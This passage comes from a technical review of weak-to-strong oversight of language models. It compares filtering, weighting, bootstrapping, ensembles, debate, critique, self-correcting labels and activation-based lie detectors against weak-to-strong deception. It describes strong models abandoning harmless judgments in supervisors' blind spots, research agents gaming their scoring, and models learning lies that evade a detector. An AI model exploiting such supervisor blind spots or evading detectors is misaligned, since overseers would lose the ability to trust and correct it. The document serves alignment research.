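Weighting beat filtering in every row, by 3.8 points on average. Much of that lead comes from the helpfulness result for Qwen, and the average across the other five rows is 2.1 points. Weighting also beat training on human labels for the entire dataset in most comparisons, but not for OPT on the combined data, where it scored 69.9% against 71.9%. Each result comes from a single run and was judged by another model.

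The benefit of weighting shrank as the strong model grew. On the combined data, weighting raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 63.3% to 73.3%, but slightly lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score, from 81.4% to 80.6%. Afzali and colleagues note that a stronger starting point leaves less room for improvement on this measure. The pattern is still not encouraging, because weak-to-strong deception is worst when the gap between supervisor and strong model is wide.

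Confidence was also unreliable when the weak model had to judge unfamiliar responses. Afzali and colleagues tried online training, in which the strong model keeps writing new responses and the weak model keeps labelling them. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 85.3% on the combined data with a dedicated reward model as the judge, 56.3% with the weak model as the judge, and 55.1% when the weak model's labels were also weighted by confidence. The new responses differed from those the weak model had learned to judge. An overseer of a far more capable model would have the same problem.

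One of their experiments comes closer to a conflict between goals. They changed the weak supervisor's training data from half harmlessness and half helpfulness to 20% harmlessness and 80% helpfulness. The strong model's harmlessness score fell by 4.4 points with weighting and by 4.9 without it, so weighting offered hardly any protection. The scores are averages, so they do not show whether the drops occurred where the supervisor was unsure.

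Confident mistakes remain a problem for any weight between 0 and 1, which can mute a wrong label but cannot correct it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further by giving each label a reliability w, the probability that it reports the true preference and not its opposite. If the model being trained gives probability p to the preference stated by the label, the probability of seeing that label is

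w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p) = ½ + (w − ½)(2p − 1)

With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. Values between ½ and 1 reduce the label's influence, and at ½ the label has none. Below ½, training makes the model favour the rejected response. With w = 0.2, for example, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the probability of the observed label from 0.26 to 0.74.

This method can correct a confident mistake only if w comes from something other than the supervisor's confidence, which is high on the labels that need reversing. The strong model's judgment could supply w, but the conflicting goal may have distorted that judgment.

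## Strengthening the supervisor with intermediate models, ensembles and debate

Filtering and weighting change how much the strong model learns from each label, but they don't add to the supervisor's knowledge, as replacing it with a better one would. If GPT-2 had judged the pair about stealing electricity with a confidence of 0.80 instead of 0.43, the pair would have left the strong-known, weak-unknown area, and GPT-2 could have detected a harmful judgment on it. Yang and colleagues found lower deception scores with better supervisors when the strong model stayed the same. But a better supervisor is hard to find when the existing one is, by assumption, the best that humans can trust.

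### Bootstrapping through an intermediate model

Burns and colleagues describe bootstrapping as a long-standing idea in alignment, in which developers would first align a model only slightly more capable than humans, then use it to align a more capable one, and so on. Yang and colleagues tested whether one intermediate model lowers the deception score. Mistral-7B was always the final strong model, and for each weak supervisor they tried every model in between, so the smallest GPT-2 had five possible intermediates. As in the main test, they trained the weak supervisor on ground truth for the first set of harmlessness pairs and used it to label the second set, but the steps after that were new.

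1. Yang and colleagues trained the intermediate model on those labels.
2. The intermediate model put its own labels on the first set.
3. They trained Mistral-7B on the intermediate model's labels and added the conflicting helpfulness goal.

The intermediate model learns harmlessness only from the weak supervisor's labels, never from ground truth. Going back to the first set makes sense because the intermediate model has already trained on the weak labels for the second set and might repeat them.

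Bootstrapping raised Mistral-7B's accuracy, and deception scores were consistently lower with an intermediate model than without one. Yang and colleagues plot the scores but don't state the size of the reduction, and they call the method's effectiveness limited, which means much of the deception remains. The consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the chains that start from one weak supervisor share a baseline, the single run in which that supervisor trained Mistral-7B directly. If that run happened to give a high deception score, every intermediate model would seem to help.

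Burns and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping improves accuracy and had mixed results. On chess puzzles, passing labels through two intermediate models before training the largest one improved performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the larger students. But they saw only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling, the task closest to Yang and colleagues' experiments. They conjecture that bootstrapping helps where PGR falls as the gap between the models widens, which happened in chess but not in the other two settings. The SimPO experiments would fit this pattern, since strong models did poorly under the weakest supervisors.

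### Why it might help

Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model knows some cases that the weak supervisor does not, which makes it harder for the strong model to deceive in those cases. But a case counts as "known" if a model can judge it after training on ground truth, and the intermediate model never had that training. Mistral-7B barely favoured the safe response in the electricity pair after training on GPT-2's labels. An intermediate model could likewise be able to judge a case and still label it badly.

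A simpler possibility is that the intermediate model's labels are more often correct where the weak supervisor is unsure. Suppose again that the supervisor labels 55 of 100 pairs about theft correctly, which gives the safe responses a margin of 10. An intermediate model that labelled 65 correctly would give them a margin of 30, and it would take stronger helpfulness data to outweigh that. The strong model would then give up fewer correct judgments about theft, even if it had no information about what any supervisor knows.

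The electricity pair suggests how much this could matter. Adding helpfulness data lowered Mistral-7B's confidence from 0.53 to 0.30, which divides the ratio of the two responses' per-token probabilities by about 2.6. If the model had started with a confidence of 0.73 or more, it would still have preferred the safe response after the ratio was divided by the same factor.

This account would also explain why bootstrapping did better than filtering, which left no labels in the weak supervisor's blind spots. Bootstrapping keeps those cases in the training data and may label more of them correctly. Researchers could test this explanation by using ground truth to correct just enough of the weak supervisor's labels to match the intermediate model's accuracy in each of the four areas. If the deception score fell as far as it does with bootstrapping, more accurate labels would be enough to explain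 the benefit.

### The intermediate model's own blind spots

Yang and colleagues calculate the score from the knowledge of the original weak supervisor and Mistral-7B, even when an intermediate model supervises Mistral-7B directly. This keeps the comparison consistent, and it makes sense if the weak supervisor stands for humans, who need to know about failures they cannot see. But the score does not show whether the remaining failures are concentrated in cases that the intermediate model cannot judge either. The following invented numbers show how that could happen.

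| | Direct training | With an intermediate model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict tax | 250 cases | 200 cases |
| Conflict tax in the strong-known, weak-unknown area | 100 cases | 60 cases |
| Part of this that is also unknown to the intermediate model | 60 cases | 50 cases |
| Deception score | 100 / 250 = 0.40 | 60 / 200 = 0.30 |
| Share of the conflict tax that neither supervisor could notice | 60 / 250 = 0.24 | 50 / 200 = 0.25 |

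The deception score falls by a quarter, but the share of losses that neither supervisor could detect rises slightly. Yang and colleagues could check for this with little extra work, because their main experiments already include a version of each intermediate model trained on ground truth.

The test also favours bootstrapping because the conflicting goal enters only at the last step. In practice, developers would probably train the intermediate model to be helpful too. It might then stop judging harmlessness correctly in the weak supervisor's blind spots and pass on wrong labels. The deception score could miss the resulting errors entirely, because it excludes errors that the labels alone would have caused.

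### Inherited errors and the missing first step

Each model in a chain can learn the mistakes of the one before it, as the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did. An intermediate model is usually smaller than the final model, so it may copy mistakes that the final model would have resisted if trained directly by the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues also leave open whether repeated bootstrapping could lead to model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when successive models train on each other's output.

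Using more intermediate models makes each gap smaller, but each one adds another round of copying. Nobody has measured how the deception score changes with the number of steps. Choosing an intermediate model is also difficult. Yang and colleagues could compare candidates because they had ground truth, but an overseer without it would not know which had worked best. Comparison also requires training each candidate and then training the final model again for each one.

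The method has a more basic problem when the weak supervisor is a human. In the experiments, researchers can use human-annotated labels to find the errors of every model in the chain. But the first model above human level will make errors that humans cannot check, so the original problem returns at the first step. A small first step would make the problem easier, but there may be no model that is only slightly more capable than people on every topic it has to label, because a model can be far better than people at one task and worse at another.

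### Pooling several weak supervisors

Several weak models can together form a better supervisor than one alone if they make different mistakes. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts AdaBoost to work on individual tokens. AdaBoost trains classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

1. Train a weak model on labelled answers and calculate its error ε, the weighted share of tokens it predicts wrongly. All tokens start with equal weight.
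2. Give the model a voting weight of log((1 − ε) / ε) + log(ε₀ / (1 − ε₀)), where ε₀ is the pretrained model's error before any of this training.
3. Increase the weight of every token the model got wrong, and train the next model on a sample that favours those tokens.
4. After up to five rounds, let the models label new questions together. They choose each token from the weighted sum of their predictions.

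A model's voting weight is positive only if its error is below ε₀. If ε₀ is 0.6, a model with an error of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with an error of 0.5 gets 0.41.

Agrawal and colleagues used ensembles of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models to supervise a 7-billion-parameter one on multiple-choice questions. On three datasets, the larger model's accuracy was 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points higher than with labels from a single weak model, and within 0.9 points of training on ground truth. The larger model also trained on the data that humans had labelled for the weak models. With those human labels alone, it reached 56.0% accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions. Adding a single weak model's labels raised this to 56.7%, while adding the ensemble's labels instead raised it to 58.7%.

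Labelling is slower with this method because every weak model has to process every token. Agrawal and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and left reward modelling to future work. They included no conflicting goal and did not measure deception. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* comes closer to preference-based alignment. It uses an ensemble of weak models to simulate the variety of human opinions and trains the strong model with DPO, but its goal is to make the strong model more reliable in general.

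An ensemble can raise average label accuracy while making the labels worse on topics where its members are usually wrong. Suppose three supervisors vote on each preference pair, and each is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs about a difficult topic, with independent errors within each group. The majority vote is then right on 97% of the ordinary pairs and 35% of the difficult ones. If a fifth of the pairs are difficult, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, even though the labels on the difficult topic are less accurate than a single supervisor's.

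Averaging confidences can work better than voting if one model is highly confident in the better response. If three models' confidences in that response are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, a majority vote picks the worse response, but the average is 0.60, which gives the correct label. That average is still below the 0.75 needed for the case to count as known.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how much models' errors overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It builds on a simpler measure that corrects for chance. Two models with 90% accuracy whose errors are independent will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect overlap. The new measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to their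 answers, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An ensemble of highly capable supervisors may therefore be less diverse than its size suggests, and its members may confidently agree on the same wrong answer. The paper also reports that, across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. A strong model may therefore gain less from an intermediate model that closely resembles it.

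Similarity also affects how leniently one model judges another. Goel and colleagues asked AI judges to mark answers to difficult questions and found that the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). An intermediate supervisor from the same family as the strong model could likewise be too lenient.

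### Debate

The strong model can also help its own supervisor. In debate, two capable models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge can learn from arguments it could not have produced itself. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early test in which two models argued over answers to science questions, and a weak model used their arguments to label data for a strong one. Agrawal and colleagues describe its gains as limited.

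Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debates to train the weak supervisor. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each question for three turns. The first argued for its assigned answer, the second argued for the opposite answer and listed flaws in the first argument, and the first replied. Lang and colleagues added the transcript to the question and trained the smaller Qwen-7B on ground truth. They did this four times with different debates, then averaged the four weak models' predictions to label new questions for Qwen-14B.

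| Dataset | Weak supervisor without debate | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels with debate | Strong model, ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Debate added 0.6 to 1.1 points on the three question-answering datasets. The results on AnthropicHH, the only preference dataset, are almost meaningless because guessing would give 50% and even training on ground truth reached only 50.8%. Lang and colleagues report a PGR of 70% there, but that is 1.4 points of a 2-point gap around chance level.

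Most of the ensemble's benefit on SciQ came from the variety of debates. The strong model reached 91.7% with labels from one weak model that had read debates, and 91.8% with labels from an ensemble whose four members had all read the same ones. Giving each member separate debates raised it to 92.6%. The method needs a lot of computation, since four debates of three turns require twelve arguments per question. Longer debates did not help, because Qwen-14B handled long transcripts poorly.

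Lang and colleagues did not measure deception, and adding debate to Yang and colleagues' test would be difficult. Most of the weak supervisors in that test are GPT-2 models, which Lang and colleagues avoided because these models cannot work closely with a strong model. The debaters Lang and colleagues used also had no conflicting goal. A proper test would need debaters with the same goals as the supervised model, since a developer could not count on having a strong model without the conflicting goal.

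In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate improves a weak judge's labels. A strong model proposed and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with the same procedure without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

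Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and reports a benefit for five of eight pairs. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so a long debate may be unnecessary.

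In the pairs that benefited, judges wrongly approved fewer solutions (a drop of 7.3 to 10.0 points) and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A countermeasure to deception needs this kind of improvement. The critic should also have an advantage in the strong-known, weak-unknown area, where the strong model can judge cases that the supervisor cannot. But the judge may be unable to check the critic's claims there, and a critic with a conflicting goal may not use its knowledge to object. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no such goal, and a program could easily verify correctness in their tasks.

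Some researchers also use "debate" for a discussion among several models that ends in a vote, with no separate judge. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares this with votes by matched ensembles of small language models without discussion. For pairs, debate scored 2.2 points lower, and the gap grew to 3.4 points when each vote was weighted by the model's accuracy. Debate was significantly better only in teams made up entirely of strong models, and only by 0.4 points. When supervisors differ in ability, a weighted vote may therefore be more accurate than debate and use less compute.

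### Mutual training and critique

*MACPO* (2024), short for multi-agent contrastive preference optimization, has weak teachers and strong students train each other over several rounds. Each model learns to favour good responses from other models over bad responses of its own. The researchers obtain the bad responses by first fine-tuning each model on examples of bad behaviour. They expect a model's own bad responses to be more familiar to it than another model's, and the method penalizes this familiar behaviour directly.

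The MACPO paper describes both teachers and students as improving from round to round, but nobody has published a deception score for the method. MACPO could reduce deception if the strong model's bad responses covered topics that the weak teachers cannot judge, because those topics would then receive some harmlessness training. It could also make deception worse, because the teachers learn from the students. If a student produced a harmful response that its teacher mistook for a good one, the teacher might learn to prefer such responses and reinforce them in the next round.

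Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, require less of the supervisor. The strong model answers a question, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critique can be as general as a remark that a condition is missing or that the response should be safer. Jin and colleagues keep only relevant critiques that lead to a correct revision. They then train the strong model to predict, without seeing the critique, the same tokens it would predict if it saw the critique.

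This raised the average accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the instruction-following test IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7% at the best point in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on difficult science questions at its best point, but finished at 39.3%.

It is unclear how much the critiques themselves contribute. Before any training, Phi-4 produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 77.8% of IFEval prompts, and revising each answer after a critique raised this to 90.8%. When Jin and colleagues instead reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, the figure was still 88.0%. Much of the gain may therefore come from a second try, but they did not test revision without a critique.

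They also need to know whether the revised answer is correct in order to select critiques. A program can check this for many instructions, but an overseer could not check harmlessness judgments that are beyond the supervisor. Jin and colleagues cite weak-to-strong deception as a known failure but do not measure it. Critique is still worth testing, because a supervisor that cannot rank the two responses about stealing electricity might be able to ask for a safer answer. The strong model would then have to use its own knowledge of what is safe, and the conflicting goal could still influence how it revises.

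## Letting the strong model correct its supervisor's labels

Debate and critique use the strong model's knowledge to help its supervisor. A more direct approach is to use that knowledge to correct the labels. Where the strong model's judgment seems reliable, it replaces or adjusts the weak label, as in the second stage of Shi and colleagues' filter. Unlike filtering and down-weighting, this can turn a supervisor's confident mistake into a correct label.

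### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried an early version in 2023. In ordinary weak-to-strong training on a yes-or-no task, the strong model learns to match the supervisor's probability. The auxiliary confidence loss changes what it has to match:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × strong model's own verdict

The verdict is the strong model's current prediction, rounded to 1 above a threshold and to 0 below it. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy, −[target × log p + (1 − target) × log(1 − p)], which is smallest when the strong model's probability p equals the target. The verdict's weight, α, rises from 0 to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate early on. The full value was 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch fell above it, which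 suits data with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

Suppose a training pair has the same confidences as the pair about stealing electricity, and α and the threshold are both 0.5. The supervisor's confidence in the safe response is 0.43, and the strong model's is 0.53. Ordinary training would pull the strong model towards 0.43, which is below the threshold. The new target is 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.715, so training would instead strengthen the strong model's correct judgment.

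When α is 0.5 or more, the target favors the strong model's verdict in every disagreement, unless the supervisor is completely certain. For example, if α is 0.5, the supervisor's confidence is 0.1 and the strong model's verdict is 1, the target is 0.55. The strong model doesn't have to be confident either, because rounding treats a confidence of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

On language tasks, this loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the strong model was small, and on some datasets it helped little or made results worse. A different method worked best for predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred, the task closest to preference-based alignment. Burns and colleagues first trained the models on the text of the prompts and responses, ignoring the preferences, which improved PGR by roughly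 10–20%.

The loss also works only if the strong model does not simply copy its supervisor. If the strong model's verdict is just a prediction of what its supervisor would say, adding it to the target does not correct the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt. Average PGR with the auxiliary loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. They expect copying to be a bigger problem in future, because models trained on human text will be good at predicting human judgments.

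### Asking whether the strong model knows

A more cautious method uses the strong model's answer only when there is evidence that the model can answer correctly. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to provide that evidence. Their strong model was Qwen-14B, as in their debate experiments.

1. Qwen-14B answers science questions from ARC, for which ground truth is available. Lang and colleagues mark each question as known if the answer is right and as unknown if it is wrong.
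2. A classifier built on Qwen-14B learns to predict this mark from the question alone. Its output is called P(IK), the probability that "I know".
3. On a new dataset, every question with a P(IK) above 0.8 gets Qwen-14B's own answer as its label.
4. The other questions keep their weak labels, smoothed over similar questions: new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch. Questions that Qwen-14B represents in a similar way get more weight in the average.
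5. Qwen-14B trains on both groups of labels, while the classifier continues to train on ARC.

The smoothing changes labels only slightly. A weak label of 0.43 would rise to at most 0.487, even if every similar question had a label of 1. Smoothing can reverse only weak labels between about 0.44 and 0.56.

Lang and colleagues tested the method with two supervisors on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions that need common sense (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

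| Supervisor and dataset | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Auxiliary loss | Selective method | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
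| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best in every row, but on BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor it recovered only 15% of the gap. Three other methods left the strong model less accurate than GPT-2 in that setting: the auxiliary loss (62.2%), a loss that multiplies the two models' probabilities (61.0%), and one that adapts to how firm the labels are (62.8%). Ordinary training had barely made the strong model more accurate than GPT-2 there, so the strong model's own predictions were probably a poor source of corrections.

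The comparison favours the selective method because its classifier trains on ground truth from ARC, which the other methods never receive. Lang and colleagues also tested training the classifier without using it to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this produced 75% of the method's improvement over ordinary training on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra training on correctly labelled questions.

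It is also unclear how well the classifier works on unfamiliar material. One measure is how often it gives a known question a higher P(IK) than an unknown one, where guessing would score 50%. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 89% on SciQ and 80% on CosmosQA, but 48% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Training on GSM8K itself raised that last score to only 69%. To use the method for harmlessness, an overseer would have to train the classifier on cases people can judge and apply it to cases they cannot, and the classifier failed at a similar shift from ARC to GSM8K. Lang and colleagues themselves warn that the classifier may not be fully robust, because weak-to-strong deception exists.

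### Estimating where the supervisor goes wrong

Another option is to estimate how often the supervisor errs on each kind of case and correct its labels accordingly. In automated research by Wen and colleagues, Claude agents developed a method that does this, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. On chat preferences, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four methods tuned by people. One of those four relied on the strong model's own judgments before training, so using those judgments was not enough to score above 0.23.

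The agents' error-estimating method, called EM Posterior, reached 0.78. It treats each weak label as an unreliable measurement of the true preference.

1. Ask the strong model, before any fine-tuning, which response is better. Repeat the question with several wordings and with the responses in both orders. The average answer becomes the prior, an initial estimate of which response is better.
2. For each pair, record the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between wordings, and whether the two models agree.
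3. Estimate the supervisor's error rate as a function of these features, by finding the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable. This step needs no ground truth.
4. Combine the prior with the weak label by Bayes' rule, which gives a corrected probability for each pair.
5. Train the strong model on the corrected probabilities. Then use its new predictions to estimate the error rates again, correct the labels again and retrain. Do this twice.

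Suppose the strong model gives the safe response a probability of 0.8, and the weak label favours the harmful one. If the supervisor is right on only 60% of pairs like this, the corrected probability that the safe response is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

Suppose the strong model, judging a pair on its own, gives 80% probability to the response the supervisor rejected. If the supervisor is right on 90% of such pairs, that probability falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31, and the weak label stands. The strong model's judgment prevails if the supervisor is right on fewer than 80% of them. The less reliable the supervisor seems, the closer the corrected label comes to the strong model's own opinion.

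A method that scored 0.93 checks the weak labels against the strong model's internal activations. It searches the activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. It then gives little weight to any pair where this direction and the weak label disagree.

The agents could check their test scores without limit, and some found ways to game the scoring, so results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best hand-tuned result on code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

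Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on chat helpfulness data with Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested in production the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as EM Posterior, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

Wen and colleagues blame the first step, where the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4's base model, the version before fine-tuning, were too weak to correct many labels. If the prior in the example above were 0.52 instead of 0.8, the corrected probability would be 0.42, and the wrong label would stand even with a supervisor who is right only 60% of the time. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only asked it to answer "A" or "B" in a single token. They did not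 try letting it reason first.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no supervisor. Their algorithm starts from a few random labels and searches for a full set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also removes contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A. They used it to label 5,000 pairs with the base model of Claude Sonnet 4, trained a reward model on those labels and then trained an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The base model evidently had usable judgments about preferences, at least on that data.

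The same algorithm did no better than guessing when the researchers arbitrarily defined good poems as those that mention the sun. The labels it finds reflect the model's existing idea of quality, which may not be the one its developers want.

### The model under suspicion

All these methods can help most in the strong-known, weak-unknown area, which is also where weak-to-strong deception occurs. If the strong model has begun to favour harmful responses there, letting it correct the labels gives its judgment more influence where nobody can check it.

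The correction protected the right answer when the model's confidence was 0.53, but in the electricity pair it reinforces the wrong one. After training that included helpfulness data, Mistral-7B's confidence in the safe response was 0.30. The supervisor's label of 0.43 also favours the wrong response, but training on that label alone would raise the model's confidence. With the auxiliary loss and α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.215, so training would push the model further towards the list of methods.

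The auxiliary loss contains the term that Yang and colleagues used to create explicit conflict in reward modelling. With a threshold of 0.5, the auxiliary loss rewards the strong model for every wrong judgment, and both teams commonly gave this term a weight of 0.5. Unlike Yang and colleagues' setup, the auxiliary loss also reinforces right judgments and reduces the weight of the weak label. It could therefore lower or raise the deception score, depending largely on whether the model's judgments are right or wrong when the term takes effect.

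EM Posterior has the same weakness. If the strong model's probability for the safe response falls to 0.2, and a supervisor who is right 60% of the time correctly favours that response, the corrected probability is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27, so the method replaces a correct label with a wrong one. It also uses the strong model's predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rate, so a strong model whose predictions had shifted on questions about theft could make the supervisor look unreliable on that topic.

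A P(IK) classifier might also miss the problem. It is trained on science questions, where the model has no competing goal and a wrong answer usually means that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A model with a competing goal may have the relevant knowledge and still give a harmful answer, which a high P(IK) would then admit as a label.

None of this requires intent to deceive. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that obtain answers from a language model without labels for the task. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem, but the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Performance fell when a feature such as the character's agreement stood out to the model more than correctness did. In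 another test, the model had to sort political statements as true or false, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

Canavan and colleagues also tried methods that learn from easy labelled examples, much as the P(IK) classifier does, and found no technique reliable on any of their three kinds of challenge. Combining the two approaches, or pooling several predictors, helped only partly. After helpfulness training, a detailed and compliant answer could be a feature of this kind, and the strong model would then correct its labels towards compliance, though nobody has tested this.

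High confidence does little to rule out errors, because a strong model can be confidently wrong on cases where its supervisor is close to 50:50. Osooli and colleagues found that, of the statistics they examined, the variance of the strong model's scores was most strongly associated with such errors, and they propose it as an early warning. The auxiliary loss pushes predictions towards 0 and 1, which tends to increase this variance. The association does not show that higher variance causes the errors, but it is a reason to measure these errors when using the loss.

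### When self-correction should help

These methods might help because the strong model's only problem may be noisy labels. Suppose again that the supervisor labels 55 of 100 pairs about theft correctly, which gives the safe responses a margin of 10. If the strong model corrects 20 of the 45 wrong labels without changing any correct ones, the margin rises to 50. The larger margin could lower the deception score for the same reason that bootstrapping may have lowered it.

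Burns and colleagues' results support the first half of this argument, that self-correction reduces the influence of bad labels. In their experiments, stopping training at the best moment, before the strong model fit more of its supervisor's errors, would have improved PGR by about 15 percentage points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the auxiliary loss, so the loss had already prevented much of the damage. In a few settings, the strong model's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

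But a strong model that already leans towards harmful responses can make the labels worse. If it overturns 20 of the 55 correct labels, the margin falls from 10 to −30. The method therefore depends on the strong model's judgment still being sound when it supplies the labels. In their alignment plan, Burns and colleagues state a related assumption, that a base model may be highly intelligent but has no long-term goals of its own and so will not merely pretend to be aligned. They do not regard this as true by default and call for researchers to test it.

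Current experiments need a weaker assumption, that the conflicting goal has not yet affected the judgment that corrects the labels. Developers can make this more likely by choosing when to query the strong model. The first round of EM Posterior uses the strong model before any fine-tuning, so helpfulness training cannot have distorted its answers. Later rounds use the model being trained, and would introduce the distortion if the training data already included helpfulness data. The auxiliary loss always uses the model being trained. Under implicit conflict, where both kinds of data are present from the start, helpfulness training would already have influenced the model somewhat by the time α reached its full value.

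A saved copy of the strong model, trained only on the weak harmlessness labels, could correct those labels before helpfulness training begins. In the electricity pair, this copy would favour the safe response only narrowly, with a confidence of 0.53. This is a limitation, because the same model reached 0.99 after training on ground truth, and a copy that has seen only weak labels may have lost much of that knowledge. A base model without this training avoids the loss, but its preferences may be too faint to use, as they were with Claude Sonnet 4.

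Neither kind of copy would help if the strong model had acquired a harmful goal during pretraining. The copy would have the same goal, so comparing it with the trained model would not reveal it. An earlier copy should be a better judge than the model itself if helpfulness training has only made the model more compliant.

None of these studies reports a deception score under implicit conflict, so this remains a prediction. Testing it would require running Yang and colleagues' experiment twice, once with the earlier copy correcting the labels and once with the model in training correcting them. Each run would also need a new reference model, trained with the same correction method but without the helpfulness data. With better labels, the new reference model could get cases right that the old one got wrong. If the helpfulness data then reversed any of those judgments, they would count toward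 the conflict tax for the first time. The deception score could therefore rise even if the strong model made fewer harmful judgments overall, so the test should also count errors in the strong-known, weak-unknown area directly.

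## Using lie detectors when preferences are labelled

Once a conflicting goal has influenced the strong model, its answers may not reliably show what it knows, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, might. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector based on activations to flag probable lies to preference labellers. Depending on how they then trained the model, it either became mostly honest or learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

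### From a few reliable labels to a trained model

The method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), assumes that reliable labellers can recognize lies but are expensive, while cheap labellers tend to prefer lies unless warned.

1. Reliable labellers mark a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developers run the model on these responses and record its activations at the middle layer, at the end of each response. They fit a logistic regression that turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1. This is the lie detector.
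3. The detector scores every response in a much larger preference dataset. Responses above a chosen threshold go to a reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one.
4. The resulting preferences train the model. The detector has no further role in training.

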